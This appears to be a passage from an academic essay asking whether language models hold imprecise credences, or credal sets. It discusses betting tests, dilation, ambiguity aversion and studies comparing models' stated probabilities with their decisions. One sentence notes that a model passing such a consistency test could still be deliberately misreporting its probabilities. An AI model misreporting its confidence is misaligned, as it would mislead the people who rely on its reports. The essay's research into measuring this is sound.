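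They also tested whether the frequencies of sampled answers behave like a single probability function. They gave Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, two-step questions, and then only the second step with the answer to the first supplied. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. They measured confidence as the share of 16 runs that gave the most common answer. In 31 percent of cases, confidence was higher for the full question.

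Matta and colleagues note that either an incoherent credence or a failure of sampling faithfulness could cause such violations. Chance may also explain some of them. If the true share were one half for both questions, the full question would have the higher sampled share in about 43 percent of comparisons with 16 runs each. The result is therefore reason to doubt that sampled frequencies are coherent credences, but the 31 percent figure probably overstates the problem.

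### Beliefs that behaviour leaves open

Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argue that some credences are indeterminate because nothing about the person settles them. They start from interpretivism, the view that a person's mental state consists of the probabilities and utilities (measures of how much they value each outcome) that make the best sense of how they are disposed to behave. If several probability functions tie for the best fit, the person's credence is indeterminate between them. They conclude that a rational person may have indeterminate credences, and may sometimes be required to. In a separate argument, they suggest that someone who thinks an objective chance is indeterminate should have a correspondingly indeterminate credence.

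One could apply this argument to a language model without inspecting its internal workings. But varied answers don't guarantee a tie between probability functions, because a single number can still fit them best. The mean of the imaginary model's twenty estimates, 43.35, has the smallest average squared distance from them, and the median, 45, has the smallest average distance. An interpretivist who accepted both measures of fit might call the credence indeterminate between about 43 and 45 percent, a much narrower range than 30 to 60.

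The interpretivist can attribute the wider range to the model only by counting the written range itself, or a refusal to choose between certain bets, as behaviour that needs explaining. On this view, if a set from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the best sense of everything the model is disposed to write and do, the model has that set, even though it learned those dispositions from text. Interpretivism therefore removes much of the contrast between having a credal set and having sufficiently rich habits of writing text. Someone who thinks that a credence must be a state that causes behaviour will not accept this inference.

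### Unstable answers as a mark of imprecision

Mahtani connects imprecise credences more directly with varied behaviour. Suppose someone is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opens in time. With a precise credence of 0.45, they will reliably buy it below 45 cents and refuse it above 45 cents, and only at exactly 45 cents could they do either. With an imprecise credence from 0.3 to 0.6, they could buy or refuse at any price between 30 and 60 cents. Their choice might depend on a whim or a coin toss, and it might change five minutes later without their having learned anything new.

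Mahtani calls this instability typical of imprecise credences but not necessary for them. She also considers how someone with unstable bets could have a precise credence. It might be an average of all the bets they would make, for instance, or a fact about their brain. Response noise would also produce a band of unstable prices. So even for people, instability isn't conclusive evidence of imprecision.

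Mahtani's *The Dispositional Account of Credence* defines a person's credal state as all the choices they would make across similar situations in a betting test proposed by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. In the test, the person names the rate at which they would exchange a bet for a fixed sum, before they learn the size of the stake or which side they will take. For a fair coin, a rational person would name 0.5 in every similar situation. For the claim that a neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard, they might name 0.4 in one situation and 0.6 in another, with the same evidence in both.

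Formally, each situation corresponds to the set of credence functions that fit the person's choices in it, and the whole state is a set of these sets. The choices must be coherent within each situation but need not be coherent across them. A person can therefore rationally name 0.4 for the claim about the sardines on one occasion and 0.6 on another, but not 0.4 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation on the same occasion.

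If each run of a language model counts as a separate situation, the variation between runs is part of the credal state rather than an effect of it, so the premise of a shared cause is no longer needed. The imaginary model's estimates ran from 35 to 50 percent, so its stated range of 30 to 60 would be a somewhat inaccurate report of how it is disposed to answer. However, Mahtani's account concerns instability, not the gap between buying and selling prices, so a model could have stable prices of 30 and 60 cents and show no instability of that kind.

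Mahtani developed the account for people, and applying it to models raises two difficulties. Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the instability, so changing a setting would make the model's credence precise. At a temperature of 1, the model gives a small probability to many unusual numbers, so if every number it could write counted, its credence might cover almost the whole scale.

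Someone could exclude the rarest answers as too remote, but would then need to choose a cut-off. The account also leaves out situations in which the person becomes less rational, which would exclude slips, but there is no obvious way to tell which of a model's unusual answers are slips.

### Doubts about measuring a model's credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, question whether current methods measure credences at all. They argue that when researchers write that a model is 75 percent confident, they usually mean this literally, as a claim about a mental state that helps explain what the model does. They find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, for example, but this doesn't show that the model represents degrees of confidence.

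These doubts are consistent with the hypothesis of text habits but don't establish it. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects several arguments that models can't have beliefs and treats the question as an empirical one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for judging whether an internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A match between a stated range and the sampling spread would be little evidence about use, because a model could produce both without relying on either for anything else.

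Keeling and Street have separate objections to each method of measurement. A single written percentage is partly a matter of chance, since the model could have written another. They find repeated percentages more promising. If a model wrote 95 percent most often in 100 runs, and nearly all its other answers were between 93 and 97, they think one could plausibly infer a confidence of about 95 percent. This treats the scatter as noise around a precise credence, whereas on Mahtani's account it would be part of an imprecise one, and the data alone are not enough to choose between these readings.

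Sampling settings can distort how much a model's answers vary, so Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens. Even with those settings, they find no positive account of why the distribution of a model's answers should reliably reflect its credences.

Token probabilities raise a different problem because they apply to words, whereas credences apply to claims. Suppose a model is asked whether the bridge will open in time and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36, "Sure" 0.02, "No" 0.40, "Unlikely" 0.12, "Perhaps" 0.06 and everything else 0.04. The table shows the results of applying three rules that Keeling and Street discuss.

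| Rule for the credence | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Probability of "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.36 + 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Share of "Yes" and its synonyms among all yes and no answers | 0.38 / 0.78 | 0.49 |

They reject all three rules. The last rule ignores "Unlikely" and "Perhaps", although both words express an attitude to the claim, and it is unclear how to combine a word's probability with the confidence it conveys. The rules' results differ by 13 points, nearly as much as the imaginary model's estimates did over twenty runs. A researcher who pooled these results into an interval would be measuring disagreement between the rules and could mistake it for an imprecise belief.

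Keeling and Street also stress that the limitations of the three methods are connected. Written confidence, repeated answers and token probabilities all depend on the same weights, prompt and settings, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement between independent instruments.

### Different simulated speakers

Varied answers might also come from different speakers that the model imitates. Language models learn to continue text by many authors, so one run might continue as a sceptical economist would and another as an optimistic engineer would. Keeling and Street cite a related warning from other researchers, that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities simply by imitating a well-calibrated person. If $P(s)$ is the probability that the model imitates speaker $s$, the probability that it writes the number $x$ is

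$$P(x)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(x\mid s).$$

This has the same form as the mean of a second-order distribution, in which each possible probability is weighted by how plausible it is. Here, though, the weight $P(s)$ is how likely the prompt is to bring out a certain kind of speaker. If optimists wrote most of the training text about the bridge, their estimates might dominate the average even if the model had also learned that optimists are usually wrong about such projects.

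The simulated speakers aren't a credal set either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a credal set as a committee of probability functions that together represent one person's belief. Simulated speakers answer one at a time, and each could have a precise credence. Developers train chat models to answer as a single assistant, which may reduce the number of speakers a model imitates, but the assistant could still take different positions in different runs.

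Researchers could test for simulated speakers by asking for a range and then a point estimate in the same answer. If the model simulates an economist whose range is 25 to 45 percent in some runs and an engineer whose range is 45 to 65 percent in others, the range and the estimate should move together between runs. If the model instead has one stable credal set and reports it well, the range should stay near 30 to 60 percent while the estimates vary inside it. A moving range wouldn't prove that the model simulates several speakers, because a model that used a different slice of one distribution each time would show the same pattern. But a stable range with varying estimates would count against both explanations.

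### Credal sets that engineers build

Engineers can also build a credal set from several models, even if none of those models has one itself. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train several adapters for the same language model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They train each adapter with different settings and on a different random sample of the same data. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that any adapter gives it.

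Suppose five adapters give probabilities of 0.30, 0.42, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 that the bridge will open in time. Their range, 0.30 to 0.60, matches the imaginary model's stated range, though each adapter gives only one probability. The range across adapters shows how much the result depends on training choices that the data don't settle. It doesn't show that any one adapter is unsure about the probability. Adding a sixth adapter could only widen the range or leave it unchanged, so the width depends partly on how many adapters the engineers train.

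The combined system does use its set, committing to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. For the bridge, "no" has a range of 0.40 to 0.70, which overlaps with the range for "yes", so the system would present both answers. On multiple-choice questions it committed to an answer 73 to 91 percent of the time, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the text that accompanied the questions, the share of questions on which it committed fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent. Because the set guides what this system does, the case for attributing a credal set to it is stronger than the case for attributing one to a model that only writes "30 to 60 percent".

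A set built from samples may not represent beliefs about a claim. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, had four models write 100,000 stories with five sampling methods. For each prompt, they measured how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They drew the smallest convex shape around these measurements and called it a credal set. Its points are diversity scores, so it gives no lower or upper probability for any claim.

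Garces Arias and colleagues attribute 39.4 to 72.0 percent of what they call epistemic uncertainty to the choice of sampling method, which a user can change without giving the model any new information. The intervals that Yang and colleagues build from repeated estimates do concern probabilities of answers, but they also depend on sampling settings. If such an interval matched a stated range, that would show that the range predicts the model's answers under those settings. A researcher would still need separate evidence that either the interval or the range represents a belief.

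## Choices and updates that tell a set from a mixture

A model with a credal set from 0.3 to 0.6 may give the same written answers as one with a precise mixture of 0.45, but its choices could differ. An agent with the mixture can rank any two bets by expected payoff, whereas an agent with the set may find that some probability functions in the set favour one bet and some the other. The two can also lead to different credences after the agent learns something new.

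### Buying and selling prices

Suppose a ticket pays 100 cents if the Messina bridge opens in time. A risk-neutral agent with the mixture cares only about expected payoff, while a cautious agent with the set trades only if every function in the set gives a positive expected gain.

The gap between buying and selling prices depends on the decision rule as well as the set.

| Belief and rule | Buys below | Sells above |
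|---|---|---|
| Mixture, expected payoff | 45 cents | 45 cents |
| Set, every function must approve | 30 cents | 60 cents |
| Set, weight of 0.7 on the worst case and 0.3 on the best | 39 cents | 51 cents |
| Set, midpoint | 45 cents | 45 cents |

A model without a gap could therefore still have a set, and risk aversion can create a gap even with a precise credence.

Researchers can check for risk aversion with gambles whose chances are known. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between a gamble and a sure amount. It took the gamble in 99 percent of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 3 percent where it had the lower. GPT-4o-mini took 54 percent of the worse gambles, so researchers could infer little about its credences from its betting prices.

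Yes-or-no offers are probably safer than asking a model to name its prices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for buying and selling prices for everyday items such as mugs and notebooks. Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average but accept $5.17 for the same items. Every model they tested had a higher average buying price than selling price, which neither a set nor a mixture predicts.

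### Small improvements

If a model chooses the bridge ticket in half its runs and 45 cents in cash in the other half, it may be undecided, or it may be nearly indifferent and choosing noisily. Changing the amount of cash can help separate these explanations. The table shows how often four imaginary agents would take the cash. The noisy agent's estimates of the ticket's value are spread evenly from 30 to 60 cents.

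| Cash offered | Mixture, no noise | Mixture, noisy estimates | Set, coin toss when undecided | Set, one function picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | 0% | 17% | 50% | 17% |
| 44 cents | 0% | 47% | 50% | 47% |
| 46 cents | 100% | 53% | 50% | 53% |
| 55 cents | 100% | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 65 cents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One extra cent settles the choice for the agent without noise. It makes no difference to the undecided agent that tosses a coin, since 46 cents is still within its range. The noisy agent's choices also change little at 46 cents, so a researcher would need about 900 runs to distinguish 53 percent from 50. At 55 cents, twenty runs would usually be enough.

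The last column is identical to the one for noisy estimates. If an agent with a set of probability functions picks one at random for each choice, this test can't distinguish it from an agent with a noisy precise credence.

An agent that considers only the worst case would value the ticket at 30 cents and take any larger amount of cash instead, as would an agent with a precise credence of 0.3. But the worst-case agent would value a ticket that pays if the bridge doesn't open in time at 40 cents, while the agent with the precise credence would value it at 70.

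Models may also tend to break ties in one direction. When a gamble and a sure amount had equal expected values, GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 28 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 32 percent, according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. The chances were known, so these choices don't suggest a credal set. A researcher should improve each option in turn to avoid mistaking this tendency for a preference.

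### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no satisfactory rule connects credal sets with choices. In his example, a bookmaker offers someone two bets on a claim, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person cares only about money, knows both offers are coming and learns nothing about the claim between them.

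Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga holds that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one. Anyone with a precise credence would do so, because Bet A has a positive expected payoff for credences below 0.6 and Bet B for credences above 0.4. But someone with a set of credences from 0.1 to 0.8 might find both bets optional, reject both and miss the guaranteed $5.

The same problem arises for the bridge. Suppose a trader offers to buy a ticket from the agent for 58 cents and then to sell the agent one for 42. Accepting both offers earns the agent 16 cents whatever happens. The agent with the mixture accepts both, but the cautious agent with the set rejects both because it sells only above 60 cents and buys only below 30. It would accept the two offers as a package, since the package has an expected gain of 16 cents under every function in the set.

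One reply, which Elga attributes to Levi, is that rejecting both bets can be rational because an agent doesn't have to use the same probability function for both choices. Elga finds this implausible but admits having no further argument against it. The midpoint rule avoids the problem, but only by making the agent bet as if it had a precise credence.

Another reply is that acting narrows the set. If the agent refuses to sell at 58 cents, it keeps only the functions that support this refusal, so its range becomes 0.58 to 0.60 and it buys at 42 cents. Elga objects that the agent's opinion would then change without new evidence. For example, deciding to wear a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain.

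Defenders of sets can instead require a person who rejects Bet A to plan to accept Bet B, or say that rejecting both is an irrational sequence of individually rational choices. Elga replies by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not she has already rejected Bet A, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept it in one case but not the other. Supporters of resolute choice disagree because they think rationality can require people to keep to their plans.

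Elga's argument is about what rationality requires, so even if it succeeds, a language model could still have a credal set. The replies also suggest an experiment in which a researcher makes both offers in one conversation and then asks for the model's range. If the model rejected the first offer and accepted the second, a new range of 58 to 60 percent would suggest that it had narrowed its set, while an unchanged range would suggest that it was following a plan. If it rejected both, the researcher should repeat the offers with an urn known to contain 45 winning balls out of 100. Rejecting both again would suggest a general reluctance to bet.

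### Evidence that widens a credal set

New evidence can widen the range for a claim, an effect called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Roger White. Someone who knows whether a claim A is true writes the true statement, "A" or "not A", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. If the coin lands with "A" facing up, an observer learns that it landed heads if and only if A is true.

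Let $a$ be the probability of A before the toss. The toss is independent of A, so

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{heads if and only if A})=\frac{a/2}{a/2+(1-a)/2}=a.$$

The credence in heads therefore becomes whatever the credence in A was. With the set, it goes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.3 to 0.6. With the mixture, it goes from 0.5 to 0.45. If the coin lands with "not A" facing up, it becomes 0.4 to 0.7 with the set and 0.55 with the mixture.

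White considers dilation a defect of credal sets. In White's example, the observer knows nothing about A, so the credence in heads will spread from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1 whichever side of the coin faces up. If the observer knows this in advance, it seems odd for the credence to be 0.5 now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a range leaves out part of the belief. Both outcomes give the same range for heads but different sets of probability functions, because every function in one set gives "A" facing up a probability of 1 and every function in the other gives it 0. Each function also follows the ordinary rules for learning from evidence, and whether "A" faces up is irrelevant to heads only for functions that give A a probability of exactly 0.5.

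Dilation can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays 100 cents if the coin lands heads. Before the coin lands, both agents would buy it. Once "A" faces up, the agent with the mixture would still buy it, but the cautious agent with the set would pay less than 30 cents and so would refuse. This partly undermines I. J. Good's result that, roughly, new information has positive expected value.

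### Dilation in a model's answers

To test a model, a researcher needs a claim whose answer is settled but unknown to the model. The bridge claim is unsuitable because nobody yet knows which version to write on the heads side. The table shows what the model should write in separate sessions if its credence in A is the same as in the earlier examples.

| Question | Set | Mixture | Model that ignores the coin's message |
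|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is A? | 30 to 60 percent | 45 percent | Either answer |
| How likely is heads before the toss? | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| How likely is heads if "A" faces up? | 30 to 60 percent | 45 percent | 50 percent |
| How likely is heads if "not A" faces up? | 40 to 70 percent | 55 percent | 50 percent |

An answer of 50 percent after the toss may be a simple mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hart and Titelbaum's suggestion that learning an "if and only if" statement is unintuitive even for people with precise credences.

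A wide range after the toss doesn't prove that the model has a set either. A model with a second-order distribution might report quantiles of that distribution instead of its average, and its range for heads would then widen as one would expect from its range for A. Offering a heads ticket at 40 cents helps tell the two apart, because an agent that acts on the average would still buy the ticket after "A" faces up, while the cautious agent with the set would refuse.

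Familiarity with textbook cases could spoil the test. White's puzzle has a large literature, and a model that recognises it might repeat the standard answer for credal sets. It could also copy its range for A or calculate the answer from the formula, and it could do either without having a credal set. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) raises a similar concern about choices, suggesting that models' responses to framing may reflect human decision patterns embedded in language.

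A researcher could make copying harder by changing the story and using a coin that lands heads only 20 percent of the time. If the coin lands heads if and only if A is true, the probability of heads becomes

$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a+0.8(1-a)}.$$

The set now gives a range from about 10 to 27 percent, and the mixture gives 17 percent. A reasoning model could still calculate these numbers. Offering the model tickets in separate sessions, without asking for a probability, would help to show whether the range also affects its choices.

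### Ambiguity aversion in language models

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known chances over bets with unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg's classic example uses the kind of urn that Levi discusses, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No precise credence fits both preferences if the person maximises expected payoff, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

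A credal set with a worst-case rule fits both choices. The lowest probability is 1/3 for red versus 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" versus 1/3 for "red or yellow". Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue that people may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, which can produce the same choices even with precise credences.

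Tak and colleagues tested ambiguity aversion with two urns of 50 balls each. One held 25 red and 25 black, and the other held red and black in an unspecified proportion. Drawing red from either urn won the same prize. Most of the small open models they tested chose the urn with the known proportion nearly every time, much more often than people typically do. Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

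These choices are weak evidence for credal sets. An agent that gives red a precise probability of 0.5 in the unknown urn would be indifferent between the urns, so a slight tendency to favour known chances would make it choose the known urn every time. The bets also paid only for red, so an agent that expected fewer red balls than black in the unknown urn would choose the same way.

A better test would include bets on black and raise the prize for the unknown urn. If the known urn pays $30, an indifferent agent should switch when the unknown urn pays $31. A worst-case agent that gives red in the unknown urn a range from 0.3 to 0.7 would switch only if that urn paid more than $50.

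Most published tests used older models, and newer ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic psychology questions to 12 models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier. On the six preference questions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, which often violated expected utility theory. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of these questions and Claude 2 to one. On the belief questions, larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains the trend in preferences. If so, a model could learn to choose like an ambiguity-averse person without having a credal set.

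### Removing ambiguity attitudes from ranges

Even if an agent has a credal set, its bets reflect both the set and its attitude to ambiguity. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, show how this distorts the matching probability, which is the share of red balls in a known urn that makes someone indifferent between betting on red and betting on a claim. With $\ell$ and $u$ for the ends of the person's range and $\alpha$ for the weight they put on the worst case, the matching probability is

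$$m=\alpha\ell+(1-\alpha)u.$$

For a range from 0.3 to 0.6 and $\alpha=0.7$, the matching probability is 0.39. For the opposite claim, whose range is 0.4 to 0.7, it is 0.49. Someone with a range from 0.39 to 0.51 who considers only the worst case would give the same two answers. The two answers give two equations in three unknowns (the two ends of the range and $\alpha$), so we can't separate the width of the range from the person's attitude.

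Their solution is to compare the claim with an urn that is itself ambiguous. The person knows that at least a share $r$ of the balls are red and at least a share $b$ are blue, but not the colours of the rest. The probability of red then runs from $r$ to $1-b$. The researcher looks for an urn that makes the person indifferent both between betting on the claim and betting on red, and between betting against the claim and betting on blue:

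$$\alpha\ell+(1-\alpha)u=\alpha r+(1-\alpha)(1-b),$$
$$\alpha(1-u)+(1-\alpha)(1-\ell)=\alpha b+(1-\alpha)(1-r).$$

Unless $\alpha$ is 0.5, the only solution is $\ell=r$ and $u=1-b$, whether the agent is slightly or extremely cautious. For the bridge, the matching urn has 100 balls, of which at least 30 are red and at least 40 are blue. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the agent follows the midpoint rule and the two equations become equivalent, so the width remains unknown.

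Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the method on people in three experiments with real rewards. The ranges were usually wider when people had less information. One experiment also asked people to state a range. These stated ranges were similar in aggregate to the choice-based ones, but tended to be wider when people had a lot of information. This is some of the best evidence that people's stated ranges reflect how they choose, but it doesn't show the same for models.

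The width of a probability range and the attitude toward ambiguity can also vary separately. In an experiment, Henkel (2023) found that how much ambiguity people perceived was unrelated to how much they disliked it. Tak and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations to induce sadness, and the model chose the known urn less often even though its information hadn't changed.

To apply the urn method to a model, a researcher must assume that the model treats ambiguous urns and ordinary claims the same way. That may be false if the model has learned a special response to urn problems from textbooks. The researcher also needs enough different bets. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) includes an application to language models in which the beliefs had at least 64 free parameters but the choices provided only 29 independent comparisons. More answers to the same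 bets could not have identified the beliefs.

### Decisions and stated probabilities in separate sessions

A model's choices can change while its stated probabilities stay almost the same. In an investment experiment in Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), showing models irrelevant images with a positive mood raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed their stated probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) suggests a closer connection, finding that models' decisions about taking on contracts were approximately rational given their own stated chances of success.

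Yamin and colleagues test the connection between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions without assuming particular preferences. In one session, they ask the model for the probability that a patient has a condition. In another, they give it the same evidence and ask it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separate sessions prevent the written probability from influencing the decision.

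Their main test asks whether the decision carries information about the patient that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model says 30 percent for 100 patients, diagnoses the condition in some and rules it out in others. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often, its decisions used information that the 30 percent didn't express. Formally, for an agent whose choices depend on the evidence only through its stated probability $p$, the action $A$ and the true condition $\theta$ should be independent once $p$ is known:

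$$A\perp\theta\mid p.$$

A second test checks whether higher stated probabilities move choices towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children), with 200 cases each. The table shows how much adding the action improved predictions of the true condition, and the number of tasks in which choices clearly moved in the right direction.

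| Model | Average reduction in prediction error | 95 percent interval | Tasks with a clear match in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | -1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | -4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

A more sensitive statistical test found some extra information in the actions for all 16 combinations of model and task. Most of the remaining results on direction were consistent with choices that stayed level or moved in the right direction. The one clear violation was Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

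Response noise may explain part of the extra information in a model's decisions. If a model's credence is 0.45 but it writes "35%" in one session, a decision based on the 0.45 will carry information that the written number lacks. Averaging several written probabilities before running the test would reduce this noise. Yamin and colleagues also note that passing the test would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

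A researcher could extend the method to ranges by asking for a lower and an upper probability in one session and a decision in another. If the two ends capture everything relevant that the model has inferred, then

$$A\perp\theta\mid(\underline{p},\overline{p}).$$

To show that the range's width affects the model's decisions, the researcher should also check whether width predicts the decision among cases with the same point estimate. Suppose a model diagnoses a condition only when the probability is above 60 percent, and it gives one patient a range of 62 to 78 percent and another a range of 50 to 90 percent. If it has a mixture that gives a precise probability of 70 percent for both patients, it should diagnose both. If it has credal sets and diagnoses only when every probability in the set is above 60 percent, it should diagnose the first patient and defer on the second.

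Two numbers may predict decisions better than one simply because they are less noisy together, so a fair comparison would test the two ends of a range against two separate point estimates. If wider ranges still led to more deferrals, the width would be affecting decisions, though a second-order distribution with ambiguity aversion could produce the same pattern. This result would go further than Yang and colleagues' finding that models' chosen answers fit the highest lower probability, because the ranges and the decisions would come from separate sessions.
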